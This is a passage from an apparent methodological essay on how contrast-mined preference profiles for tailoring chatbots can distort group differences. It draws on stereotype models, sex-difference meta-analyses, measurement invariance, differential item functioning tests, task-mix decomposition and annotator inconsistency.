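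$$R = \frac{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{comparison group})}$$

and assume that traits with a high $R$ come to mind most easily, so that people overestimate how common they are. One of their examples is the belief that Florida's residents are elderly. Only about 17% are, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as it is in the United States as a whole. But the over-65s are the bracket in which Florida's share exceeds the national share by the largest factor. Someone who tries to picture the age of a Floridian ends up answering an easier question, which is what age sets Floridians apart.

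In one version of the model, people multiply the true share of each trait by $R^\theta$ and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If $\theta$ is 0, their beliefs are accurate. If $\theta$ is 1, someone comparing novices with experts will overestimate the rare trait much more than the common one. They will believe that 38% of novices favour everyday analogies, when 12% do, and that 89% favour runnable code, when 85% do.

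For averages, Bordalo and colleagues derive a simpler approximation, which works best when the two groups are similar:

$$\text{believed mean} = (1+\gamma) \times \text{own mean} - \gamma \times \text{other group's mean}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how far people's estimate for one group shifts away from the other group, as a fraction of the real gap. Suppose 60% of novices and 40% of experts favour step-by-step guidance, and $\gamma$ is 0.25. People will then believe the figures are 65% and 35%. Since both errors widen the gap, the believed gap is $1+2\gamma$ times the real one, or 30 points instead of 20. People therefore believe in a gap only when one exists, and they get its direction right. Psychologists call this the "kernel of truth" in a stereotype.

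Bordalo and colleagues tested the equation on two American surveys in which people gave their own views and guessed the views of liberals and conservatives, or of Democrats and Republicans. The believed difference was larger than the real one in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. In the survey of moral attitudes, beliefs about conservatives rose by 1.02 points for each one-point increase in conservatives' actual average and fell by 0.35 points for each one-point increase in liberals' average. If people judged conservatives only by what conservatives think, their beliefs would have no reason to change with the liberal average.

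These figures support the direction of the effect better than the exact formula, which pairs a $\gamma$ of 0.35 with a coefficient of 1.35 on the group's own mean. The other survey asked people to place the parties, and a party's platform may be more extreme than the views of ordinary liberals or conservatives. Bordalo and colleagues also cite many studies in which beliefs about race and gender were roughly accurate, so exaggeration isn't universal. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues have since applied the same equation to language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (2025).

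### Choosing features by ratio or by gap

In this model, people automatically favor a group's distinctive features when they recall it. A developer who mines for contrasts does this deliberately and goes further. In the version of the model that best matched the political surveys, people forget only the two or three least representative positions on a scale, which Bordalo and colleagues describe as a moderate departure from accuracy. A profile that keeps ten of 200 features omits the other 190.

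The two selection rules are not identical, because a developer may rank features by the absolute gap instead of the ratio:

| Feature | Novices | Experts | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step guidance | 60% | 40% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Everyday analogies | 12% | 3% | 9 | 4 |
| Runnable code | 85% | 80% | 5 | 1.06 |

Ranking by gap puts step-by-step guidance at the top, and ranking by ratio puts everyday analogies there. Runnable code comes last either way.

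The absolute gap offers some protection against rare traits. A 20-point gap requires at least 20% of the group to favour the feature, whereas a ratio of 4 could come from 0.4% and 0.1%. The ratio also depends on how the developer words the feature. If the feature is "doesn't need runnable code", the shares are 20% of experts and 15% of novices, and the ratio rises from 1.06 to 1.33, while the gap stays at 5 points.

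The language model that assigns GPA's scores could be basing them on either the difference or the ratio between how common a preference is in each group. Mondal and colleagues describe low-scoring preferences, such as the use of examples, as "non-discriminative", but examples could score low whether nearly everyone in both groups wants them or hardly anyone does.

Replacing ratios with gaps doesn't remove the problem. Bordalo and colleagues prove a result about mutually exclusive options that holds for any measure of difference. If two groups rank the options in the same order of popularity, then for at least one group the most distinctive option is not the most popular. Suppose every user has one favourite format:

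| Favourite format | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 52% |
| Short answer | 30% | 38% |
| Diagram | 20% | 10% |

A contrast-mined profile would rank diagrams first for novices and short answers first for experts, although about half of each group would choose a worked example. The option most distinctive of novices is the least distinctive of experts, so an option that both groups like best can't be at the top of both lists.

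When two groups rank the options in opposite orders, the most distinctive option in each group is also its most popular. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of the stereotype that Swedes are blond and other Europeans are dark-haired. A contrast-mined profile of such groups would be a fair description of both, so the risk of misdescribing a group is greatest when the groups are much alike.

### Changing the comparison group

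Whether a trait is distinctive depends on the comparison group. Only about 10% of the Irish have red hair, but they have a reputation for it because it is even rarer elsewhere in Europe. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that if the Irish were compared with the Scots, a more plausible stereotype would be that they are Catholic.

They tested this dependence with pictures of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. Some participants saw boys in the same mix of colours. Others saw boys in purple and blue, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. Participants looked for 15 seconds, answered a few unrelated questions, and then said which colour was most common in each group. When both groups wore the same colours, 35% of answers wrongly named the less common colour. When the less common colour was unique to the group, 46% did, although the girls'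 shirts were the same in both conditions. Across the wider set of experiments, the effect was in the predicted direction in eight of eleven samples.

The comparison group has a modest effect on what people remember, but it can change a mined profile completely. Suppose a developer has these figures:

| Feature | Novice programmers | Expert programmers | Novice spreadsheet users |
|---|---|---|---|
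| Correct answer first time | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Runnable code | 85% | 80% | 25% |
| Plain language | 70% | 45% | 72% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 60% | 40% | 62% |

With a minimum gap of 10 points, comparing novice programmers with experts produces a novice profile of plain language and step-by-step guidance. Comparing the same novices with spreadsheet users produces a profile that contains only runnable code. Neither profile includes the correct answer, which novices want most.

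Comparing each group with all users, as the first version of GPA allowed, creates a different distortion. Novices supplied 5,800 of the 8,000 Copilot programming conversations. If 60% of novices and 40% of experts favour step-by-step guidance, the overall figure, weighted by conversations, is 54.5%. Novices are 5.5 points above it and experts are 14.5 points below. With the same 10-point minimum, the preference is listed in the experts' profile but not the novices', because novices largely determine the average used for comparison. This method therefore tends to make the smaller group look unusual and the larger one normal, regardless of which group a neutral observer would find unusual.

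### How small gaps add up

The examples so far have treated one feature at a time, and two groups with a small gap on a single feature look nearly the same. If their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, their bell curves overlap by about 92%, according to the table in W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*. Someone who used only that feature to guess which of two equally large groups a person came from would be right about 54% of the time.

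A profile has many features, and small gaps accumulate. With 25 independent features and a gap of 0.2 on each, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between the two groups' averages:

$$D = \sqrt{25 \times 0.2^2} = 1.0$$

The two groups overlap by only about 62% along the line that joins their averages. Someone who knew all 25 of a person's preferences could guess that person's group correctly 69% of the time.

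Real features are seldom independent. The general formula, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in the 1930s, is

$$D = \sqrt{\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \mathbf{d}}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the list of standardised gaps and $S$ holds the correlations between features within the groups. If every pair of the 25 features has a correlation of 0.3 and all the gaps run in the same direction, $D$ falls from 1.0 to 0.35, since a user who wants "more detail" was probably going to want "greater depth" anyway. Correlations can also increase the distance. Suppose two preferences usually go together, with a correlation of 0.5, but novices are 0.3 higher on one and experts 0.3 higher on the other. The distance is then 0.6, compared with 0.42 if the preferences were independent, because the groups differ in a direction in which individuals seldom do.

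### Hyde and Del Giudice on men and women

Psychologists have argued for two decades about whether single gaps or combined distances better describe how men and women differ. Janet Hyde's *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005) collected 46 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Of the 124 standardised gaps she could classify, 30% were no larger than 0.10 and another 48% were no larger than 0.35. Most of the meta-analyses covered abilities and behaviour on which people expected the sexes to differ, such as mathematics, verbal ability and aggression, so the topics were not chosen to show similarity. Hyde also listed exceptions, including throwing, physical aggression and attitudes to casual sex.

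Hyde also argues that findings of similarity tend to be overlooked. In 1974, Eleanor Maccoby and Carol Jacklin reviewed more than 2,000 studies, dismissed many popular beliefs about sex differences as unfounded, and judged that differences were well established in only four areas. Textbooks then reported those four areas and mostly ignored the rest, so their summaries were in effect contrast-mined profiles of the review.

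*The Distance Between Mars and Venus* (Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing, 2012) replies that averaging the gaps understates the overall difference. It gives the example of two towns that are 3 miles apart from north to south, 3 miles apart from east to west, and 3,000 feet apart in altitude. The average of these distances is 2.2 miles, but the towns are 4.3 miles apart in a straight line. In personality questionnaires completed by 10,261 Americans, the average gap between men and women across 15 traits was 0.26 standard deviations, but the combined distance was 1.49. It rose to 2.71 after a statistical model removed measurement error, and was still 1.71 without sensitivity, the trait with the largest gap. *When small effect sizes become huge* (Ward, 2023) similarly found that small and medium gaps combined into very large ones between people with and without synaesthesia, which can make people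 see colours when they read letters.

Del Giudice and colleagues calculate an overlap of 10% at 2.71. They divide the area the two curves share by the total area the curves cover, which is a stricter measure than the one behind the 92% and 62% above. The overlap would be about 18% on that earlier measure. Hyde also uses the stricter measure, which gives an overlap of 85% for a gap of 0.2.

*Controversy about average personality differences between men and women* (Gelman, 2012) quotes Hyde's objection that the method finds the combination of traits that best separates the sexes, and will produce a big difference if given enough traits. Gelman agrees that the method maximises differences but considers the analysis sensible as pure description. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a trait on which the sexes don't differ, and which has no correlation with the others, adds nothing to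 the true distance, just as altitude adds nothing to the distance between two towns at the same height. In a small sample, each extra trait would add a little to the measured distance by chance, but in a sample of 10,000 people chance can't account for much of it.

The size of the distance depends heavily on the data and the corrections, which is a better reason for caution. Cho, Chen and Wallraven (2026), in *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits*, analysed 44,324 volunteers who had completed a similar questionnaire online. They found a distance of 1.11 without correcting for measurement error. Their machine-learning models guessed a person's gender correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "female". In another sample, with only five broad traits, the distance was 0.68 and the accuracy was about 65%, compared with 61% for always guessing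 "female".

Gelman would also like to see the same calculation for the young and the old, for Democrats and Republicans, and for parents and non-parents, because a distance of 2.7 is hard to interpret without comparisons. Similarly, a large distance between novice and expert AI users would be easier to interpret if the developer had also measured the distance between other groups, such as people who use the chatbot in the morning and people who use it in the evening.

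Hyde and Del Giudice can both be right, because the single gaps measure how much the groups differ on each trait, while the combined distance measures how well someone could tell the groups apart using every trait at once. Neither implies that members of a group resemble each other. On Del Giudice's own measure, the average squared distance between two people of the same sex is twice the number of traits, which is 30 here. For a man and a woman it is 30 plus $D^2$, or about 37, where $D$ is the combined distance of 2.71. After taking square roots, a man and a woman are typically only 12% further apart than two people of the same sex.

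A rubric gives instructions feature by feature, so the gap on each feature matters more for a rubric. In the example with 25 independent features, the average novice is above the expert average on 14.5 of them, and the average expert on 12.5. Only about one novice in 850,000 is above the expert average on all 25. If the features were correlated, more novices would be, but almost none would have every preference in the profile.

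Correlation between features also affects which ones seem important. With the five broad traits, Cho and colleagues found that ranking traits by the gap on each one alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their importance to the machine-learning models. With the 15 narrower traits, which overlap more, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.6. Two developers could therefore write noticeably different profiles from the same data if one ranked features by gap and the other by their importance to a trained classifier.

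### A personality test built from differences

In the 1930s, the psychologists Lewis Terman and Catharine Cox Miles built a personality test in much the way that developers now build contrast-mined profiles. They tried out many questions, kept those that men and women tended to answer differently, and scored each answer as masculine or feminine according to which sex gave it more often. The test had more than 450 items, covering word associations, inkblots, general knowledge, interests and opinions. Terman and Miles called it the Attitude-Interest Analysis Test to hide its purpose from test-takers. Each person got a single score on a scale from masculine to feminine, and the average scores of men and women were far apart.

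A test made of items that separate the sexes will almost certainly separate them, so its success in doing so is poor evidence that it measures anything deeper. In a 1973 review of such tests, Anne Constantinople objected that psychologists had never settled what masculinity and femininity were, and had instead relied on whether items separated men from women. She also questioned the assumption that masculinity and femininity were opposite ends of one scale. On the Terman–Miles test, an interest that was more common among women counted against a man's masculinity, no matter how many men shared it.

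Sandra Bem published an alternative in 1974 that scored masculinity and femininity separately. The two scores were almost unrelated, so a person could easily be high or low on both. Bem also chose her items by contrast, keeping traits that student judges thought more desirable in one sex than in the other, but she didn't assume that more masculinity meant less femininity. GPA-FT builds in the same kind of assumption when it uses experts' preferences to write the answers that a novice is supposed to dislike.

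### When a list of differences is enough

Defenders of a rubric can say that it only lists adjustments to a default, so it can omit whatever the default already covers. Similarly, a tailor who is lengthening the left sleeve of a standard jacket doesn't need a note about the right one. Whether this defence works depends on how the developer uses the rubric.

Suppose a feature is worth $b$ to a user who favours it and costs $c$ in annoyance to a user who doesn't. If a share $p$ of the group favour it, including it by default is worthwhile when

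$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The other group's preferences don't appear in this formula. Two groups should get different treatment only if the break-even share, $c/(b+c)$, lies between their two values of $p$. If $b = c$, the break-even share is 50%. Step-by-step guidance then meets this condition, because 60% of novices and 40% of experts favour it. Giving it only to novices suits 60% of each group, whereas treating everyone alike would suit 50% of users if the groups are equally large.

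Everyday analogies fail the test because 12% and 3% are both far below 50%, so neither group should get them by default. Runnable code also fails, because both groups should get it. The entry about analogies would be justified only if an unwanted analogy did so little harm that the break-even share fell between 3% and 12%, as it might if the response just ended with an offer to provide one. To work this out, a developer needs the actual shares, not just a gap, a ratio or a score of 4 out of 5.

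Tailoring a model to a group's distinctive preferences also relies on the model already meeting the needs that groups share. If the underlying model often produces code that doesn't run, novices and experts will both complain. The logs will contain these complaints, but the comparison step will discard them because the groups agree. The most useful improvement for novices may be one that experts want just as much, and a developer who looks only at the contrast-mined profile will miss it.

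The defence also requires whoever uses the rubric to read "prefers everyday analogies" as "is more likely than an expert to prefer them", which GPA-CT's rules don't say. Wu and Bodhwani point out that recorded judgements, unlike group labels alone, let a system keep groups similar where the data show little difference. A developer could keep more of that information by printing both groups' shares beside each entry. "12% of novices and 3% of experts favour everyday analogies" contains the same contrast, and few people would read it as an instruction to give every novice an analogy.

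## Whether a measured gap is a gap in preference

Printing both groups' shares beside each entry helps only if those shares reflect what people want. A figure such as "60% of novices favour step-by-step guidance" is inferred from what people did, whether they gave a rating, chose one of two responses, or thanked the chatbot. If novices and experts do these things differently even when they want the same thing, their shares will differ.

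Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators can interpret the same question differently when they judge AI responses. Annotators often have to say which of two responses is more helpful, and one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose novice programmers tend to read it as "actionable" and experts as "informative", although both groups want fixes and explanations equally. Given a choice between a ready-made fix and an explanation of the fault, more novices than experts will mark the fix as more helpful. The profile will then describe novices as preferring fixes.

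If two groups want different things, the developer can tailor the model to each, but if they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question. Asking the same people again won't show which is true, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer twice. However, a novice who takes "helpful" to mean "actionable" may often be revealing what novices want. The developer can check by asking about the two qualities separately.

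### What measurement invariance requires

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have a formal condition for a fair comparison. Measurement invariance holds when people with the same underlying preference give the same distribution of responses, whatever their group. In William Meredith's 1993 definition,

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ and every group $g$. Here $X$ stands for the responses, $\xi$ for the underlying preference and $F$ for the distribution. Once a developer knows how much someone likes detail, the person's group should add nothing to a prediction of their answers. The groups may still like detail to different degrees.

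Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this definition to object to giving LLMs personality tests designed for humans. They explain how researchers test it with a factor model, which treats each answer as a sign of the underlying trait. Suppose people rate several detailed responses from 1 to 7. The rating of response $i$ is

$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where the intercept $\nu_i$ is the average rating from someone with $\xi = 0$, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the rating rises with each unit of preference, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

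The weakest level, configural invariance, requires ratings to cluster in the same way in both groups. It fails if novices have a single preference for detail but experts have separate preferences for explained reasoning and background information. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. It fails if a unit of preference adds a point to a novice's rating but half a point to an expert's, because the same difference in ratings then represents different amounts of preference. Scalar invariance further requires equal intercepts. It fails if one detailed response includes a beginner's glossary that lowers its rating by half a point among experts, however much they like detail.

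When the loadings are equal but the intercepts aren't, the gap between two groups' average ratings is

$$\lambda_i(\kappa_1 - \kappa_2) + (\nu_{i1} - \nu_{i2})$$

where $\kappa$ is each group's average preference. If the loading is 1, novices like detail 0.3 units more and the glossary costs 0.5 points among experts, the ratings differ by 0.8 points. Most of that gap comes from the glossary.

These tests can miss a habit that affects every rating equally. If experts rate everything half a point lower than novices do, and all the loadings are 1, a model that attributes the gap to a weaker preference among experts fits just as well. Asking people to choose between two responses avoids this, because a harsh rater still has to pick one of them.

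Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance isn't enough to compare groups' average traits when each item has only two options. The share of people who choose an option depends on how strong their preference is relative to the noise in their choices. Suppose everyone in two groups prefers the detailed answer by one unit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, 84% of the first group and 69% of the second will choose the detailed answer. A developer would see a 15-point gap between groups with identical preferences. Strict invariance rules this out because it also requires equal noise.

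### Telling a biased item from a real difference

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups tend to respond to it differently even though they have the same level of the underlying trait. Psychometricians call a real group difference in the trait "impact". If novices like detail more than experts do, that difference is impact, and novices should choose the detailed answer more often in every pair. If novices choose the detailed answer more often in one pair than experts who like detail just as much, that pair has DIF.

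To apply the idea to a preference profile, a developer needs fixed pairs of responses that many people judge. For the feature "detail", take twelve pairs that each contrast a detailed answer with a brief one. The matching score for any one pair is the number of times a person chose the detailed answer in the other eleven. In this invented example, 400 experts and 400 novices judge three of the pairs as follows, with experts first in each cell:

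| Detailed answers chosen in the other 11 pairs | Users | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 200 / 100 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 35% | 20% / 35% |
| 4–7 | 100 / 100 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 70% | 50% / 50% |
| 8–11 | 100 / 200 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 90% | 80% / 65% |
| Everyone | 400 / 400 | 42.5% / 57.5% | 42.5% / 71% | 42.5% / 54% |

Novices choose the detailed answer more often in all three pairs. In pair A, the 15-point gap is entirely impact, because matched novices and experts choose alike and more of the novices like detail. In pair B, the gap is nearly 29 points. If novices had chosen as matched experts did, the gap would have been 15 points, so DIF accounts for about 14.

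The Mantel–Haenszel test combines the comparisons within each band. In band $k$, let $R_{1k}$ and $R_{0k}$ be the numbers of experts who chose the detailed and the brief answer, $F_{1k}$ and $F_{0k}$ the same for novices, and $N_k$ the total. The common odds ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R_{1k}F_{0k}/N_k}{\sum_k F_{1k}R_{0k}/N_k}$$

and equals 1 if matched experts and novices have the same odds of choosing the detailed answer. For pair B it is 21.5/48.2, or 0.45, so a novice has about 2.2 times the odds of a matched expert.

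The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to the scale $D = -2.35 \ln \alpha$ and sorts items into three classes. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out the rules:

- Class A, negligible: $|D|$ is below 1, or not significantly different from zero.
- Class B, intermediate: everything between A and C.
- Class C, large: $|D|$ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

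A value of 1 moves a share from 50% to about 60%, and a value of 1.5 moves it to about 65%. Pair B has a value of 1.9 with a standard error of 0.4, which puts it in class C.

Pair C shows what the test can miss. Among users who seldom choose detail, novices choose it more often than experts. Among those who usually choose it, novices choose it less often. The two differences cancel exactly, so the odds ratio is 1. Logistic regression, which Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed for this purpose in 1990, can detect the pattern. It models the log-odds of choosing the detailed answer as

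$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

where $S$ is the matching score and $G$ is 1 for novices and 0 for experts. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ doesn't, the DIF is uniform, meaning that it favours the same group at every level of the score. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform. With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, pair B has a $\beta_2$ of about 0.8 and a $\beta_3$ near zero. Pair C has a $\beta_2$ of zero and a $\beta_3$ of about −0.8, because a novice's choice there depends much less on their general liking for detail.

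A flag doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 items written for American school tests, then looked for the words that led to the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Groups can be equally good at mathematics overall and still differ on one part of it.

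With preferences too, an extra gap may be real or an artefact. If the detailed answer in pair B also defines every technical term, novices may be choosing it for the definitions. In that case the developer has mislabelled a real preference and should add "defines terms" to the list of candidate features. If the layout made the brief answer hard to find on the phones that most novices used, the extra gap is an artefact. The test gives the same result in both cases, so somebody has to read the pair and perhaps ask a few people why they chose as they did.

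Comparisons between countries add the risk that translation changes an item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies DIF tests to LLMs that answer the same questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items showed significant DIF relative to English. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 32% did. Across both tests, the average shift in difficulty was large enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. People would probably show smaller shifts, because models often have much less training data in some languages. Still, a developer who gives American and Chinese users translated versions of the same pair shouldn't assume that the versions are equivalent.

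### Finding neutral pairs to match on

The matching score has to be comparable across groups before anyone can use it to test another pair. Psychometricians call the items they trust for this purpose anchor items, and contrast mining makes them hard to find.

Suppose the log-odds gap between groups on pair $i$ is $g_i = \kappa + d_i$, where $\kappa$ is the groups' real difference in liking for detail and $d_i$ is the DIF. Adding any number to $\kappa$ and subtracting it from every $d_i$ leaves the gaps unchanged. If novices lead by 0.8 on all twelve pairs, they may like detail more, or all twelve pairs may favour them for some other reason. A matching score built from these pairs always supports the first explanation, because it treats whatever the pairs have in common as the trait.

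Now suppose six pairs have a gap of 0.8 and six have none. Matching on all twelve sets the baseline at about 0.4, so the first six seem to favour novices and the other six seem to favour experts. No statistic calculated from these choices alone can show which six are neutral.

A developer who mines 200 pairs for divergence and keeps the twelve with the largest gaps in favour of novices has discarded the best candidates for anchors. When the developer tests each of the twelve against the other eleven, few will show much DIF because all have similar gaps, and the developer may conclude that the measurement is sound.

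Bringing back some discarded features, such as those that GPA's language model scored 1 or 2, may not solve the problem, because the developer selected those too, for looking alike in both groups. A gap can be near zero because a measurement difference has cancelled out a real one. It is safer to choose anchors before seeing the data, for reasons that don't depend on the gaps. For instance, novice and expert programmers have no obvious reason to read a recipe differently, so detailed and brief recipes might serve as anchors, though people may not want the same level of detail in recipes as in code.

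Test developers often refine the matching score by removing items that show DIF and running the test again. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this improves detection when most of the DIF favours one group but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. Zwick recommends refinement when nobody knows the likely pattern. Refinement can't correct a set in which nearly every item has the same bias, because the few neutral items will then appear to show DIF.

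The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* explains that DIF can also cancel out across a whole test. That may be good enough for an exam that reports only a total score, but it helps little with a rubric, which turns each feature into a separate instruction.

Screening for DIF is a search for extreme results, so the winner's curse applies to it. Suppose 12 of 200 pairs have real DIF, and the test detects half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 15 pairs, nine of them by mistake. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, likewise concludes that many flags may be false when the share of flagged items is close to 5%. Stricter rules would reduce false flags but miss more real cases. Zwick found that the rule for class C often fails to detect DIF even in large samples.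 A flagged pair therefore needs a second test on new users before the developer removes it or estimates the size of its DIF.

Conversation logs can't supply these data, because each response in a log usually has one reader. Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of people per group for each item. A developer would have to recruit people and show them all the same pairs.

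### When groups bring different tasks

Two groups can also differ because they ask for different things. Suppose users favour concise answers in 80% of debugging requests and 30% of other requests, whichever group they belong to. If debugging makes up 70% of the first group's requests and 30% of the second's, the groups favour concise answers in these shares of all their requests:

$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 65\%$$
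$$0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 45\%$$

The profile will report a 20-point gap in taste, although the groups don't differ on any task.

DIF testing checks whether matched people respond differently to the same pair. The problem here is different and could occur even if the measurement were perfect. The logs correctly record that the first group wants concise answers more often, but it wants them because of the work it brings.

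A method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 separates the two sources of a gap. Let $w_{gt}$ be the share of group $g$'s requests that belong to task $t$, and $p_{gt}$ the share of those requests in which the group favours the feature. With a bar for the average of the two groups, the overall gap is exactly

$$\sum_t \bar{w}_t(p_{1t}-p_{2t}) + \sum_t \bar{p}_t(w_{1t}-w_{2t})$$

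The first sum is the difference in preference within tasks, and the second comes from the mix of tasks. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 20 points.

The mix of tasks can even reverse a difference. Suppose the first group favours concise answers in 75% of debugging requests and 25% of others, 5 points below the second group in each case. Its overall share is still 60%, compared with 45% for the second group. A model following a profile based on overall shares would be more concise with the group that wants concision less.

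A gap that comes from the task mix can still help a system that knows only the user's group, because the first group wants concise answers more often. But a chatbot can read the request, and once it knows that the task is debugging, the group label adds no information. Acting on the label would give members of the first group short answers to questions where most of them want long ones.

GPA compares groups within each intent, which removes much of this problem. When Mondal and colleagues built rubrics without separating intents, the tailored responses won noticeably fewer comparisons. How much of the problem remains depends on how broad the intents are. Within "code debugging", both groups might favour concise answers for 90% of typing mistakes and 50% of performance problems. If typing mistakes make up three-quarters of the novices' requests and a quarter of the experts', and performance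 problems make up the rest, novices will favour concise answers for 80% of their requests and experts for 60%, so the 20-point gap reappears within a single intent.

Narrower intents would reduce this but leave fewer conversations in each. Intents can also be too narrow. If becoming an expert leads people to ask harder questions, comparing experts and novices only within very narrow tasks leaves out part of how they differ. That comparison is right for deciding how to answer a given request, but not for describing what experts need from a chatbot overall.

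### Satisfaction and expertise inferred from the same text

GPA infers satisfaction from a user's next message, but people differ in what they write when they are pleased or annoyed. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the way feedback is elicited limits how informative it is.

Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 responses and are pleased with 700 of them. The first group often says thank you and seldom complains, while the second does the opposite:

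| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 700 | 700 |
| Pleased and says thank you | 350 | 70 |
| Displeased | 300 | 300 |
| Displeased and complains | 60 | 180 |
| Positive share of labelled turns | 85% | 28% |

A classifier that reads every message correctly will still report that the first group is much more satisfied.

If one group is mostly satisfied and the other mostly dissatisfied, most of the first group's explanations will describe what pleased people, such as a clear structure, and most of the second's will describe what was missing, such as detail. A language model that compares the two lists may report that one group values clarity and the other wants more detail, even when both want the same things. Comparing praise with praise and complaints with complaints would reduce this risk. Mondal and colleagues sort the explanations by satisfaction, but their description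 of the comparison step mentions only groups and intents.

Even then, whether users reply may depend on the feature. If experts close the window once a short answer solves their problem, while novices stay to say thanks, the logs will contain too few experts who were happy with short answers.

The satisfaction labels build on SPUR, a 2024 method in which an LLM learns from labelled examples to estimate user satisfaction from a conversation. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to study how matching a user's level of expertise affects their experience, and gives each conversation a score from −100 to 100. SPUR's developers checked its scores against human judgements. Such a check can show that the scores are accurate on average, but comparing groups also requires knowing whether equally satisfied users in each group get the same score. Finding out would require a survey asking users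 in both groups how satisfied they were.

High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee a working scale either. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs rate social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech, using questions that earlier researchers had developed with 11,143 human annotators. The LLMs mostly agreed with each other about whether comments called for violence. But when Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a measurement model, the steps of the five-point scale for that question were out of order, so a higher rating didn't reliably mean more of the quality being measured. The group a comment targeted also affected the LLMs' ratings differently from humans' ratings. GPA would benefit from the same checks because it relies on LLM labels throughout and on a five-point score for every difference.

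Labels for expertise can create a gap by themselves. The circularity in GPA's labels, where asking for depth is part of what makes someone look like an expert, can have a large effect even if the classifier is good. Suppose half of all users are experts, and half of the experts and half of the novices ask for technical depth. The chance that the classifier labels someone an expert depends on both things:

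| | Asks for depth | Doesn't ask for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Real expert | 95% | 75% |
| Real novice | 25% | 5% |

The classifier labels 85% of users correctly. Real experts and novices are equally likely to ask for depth, but 60% of the users it labels experts do so, compared with 40% of those it labels novices. The labelling errors create this entire 20-point gap because they depend on the preference under study. Random errors would have shrunk a real gap.

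Labelling each user from their other conversations would help if requests for depth varied from day to day, but not for people who always ask for depth. A more independent label could come from a short quiz, a job title or a question about years of experience. The developer could collect such labels from a few hundred users and check whether the gaps in the profile persist when they replace the old ones.

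### People who answer inconsistently

A measured preference may also be unstable or not exist. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is higher than the overall rate presumably because people with many pairs were more consistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of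 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent, but some of those differences were justified because the prompts weren't equally harmful. In 17% of the pairs that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

They then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the same person had rated the same exchange more than once. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that nobody was likely to have a stable preference about the content. In one case, an annotator had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These labels depend on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. PRISM also shows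 people several models' responses side by side at the start of a conversation, so the same greeting may be rated differently depending on which responses appear beside it.

The experiments measure whether individuals agree with themselves. They don't test whether novices and experts, or Americans and Chinese, read a question differently, so the argument about "helpful" remains untested. Inconsistency can still produce a group gap, because noisier choices pull a group's share towards 50%, as in the example of 84% and 69%. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

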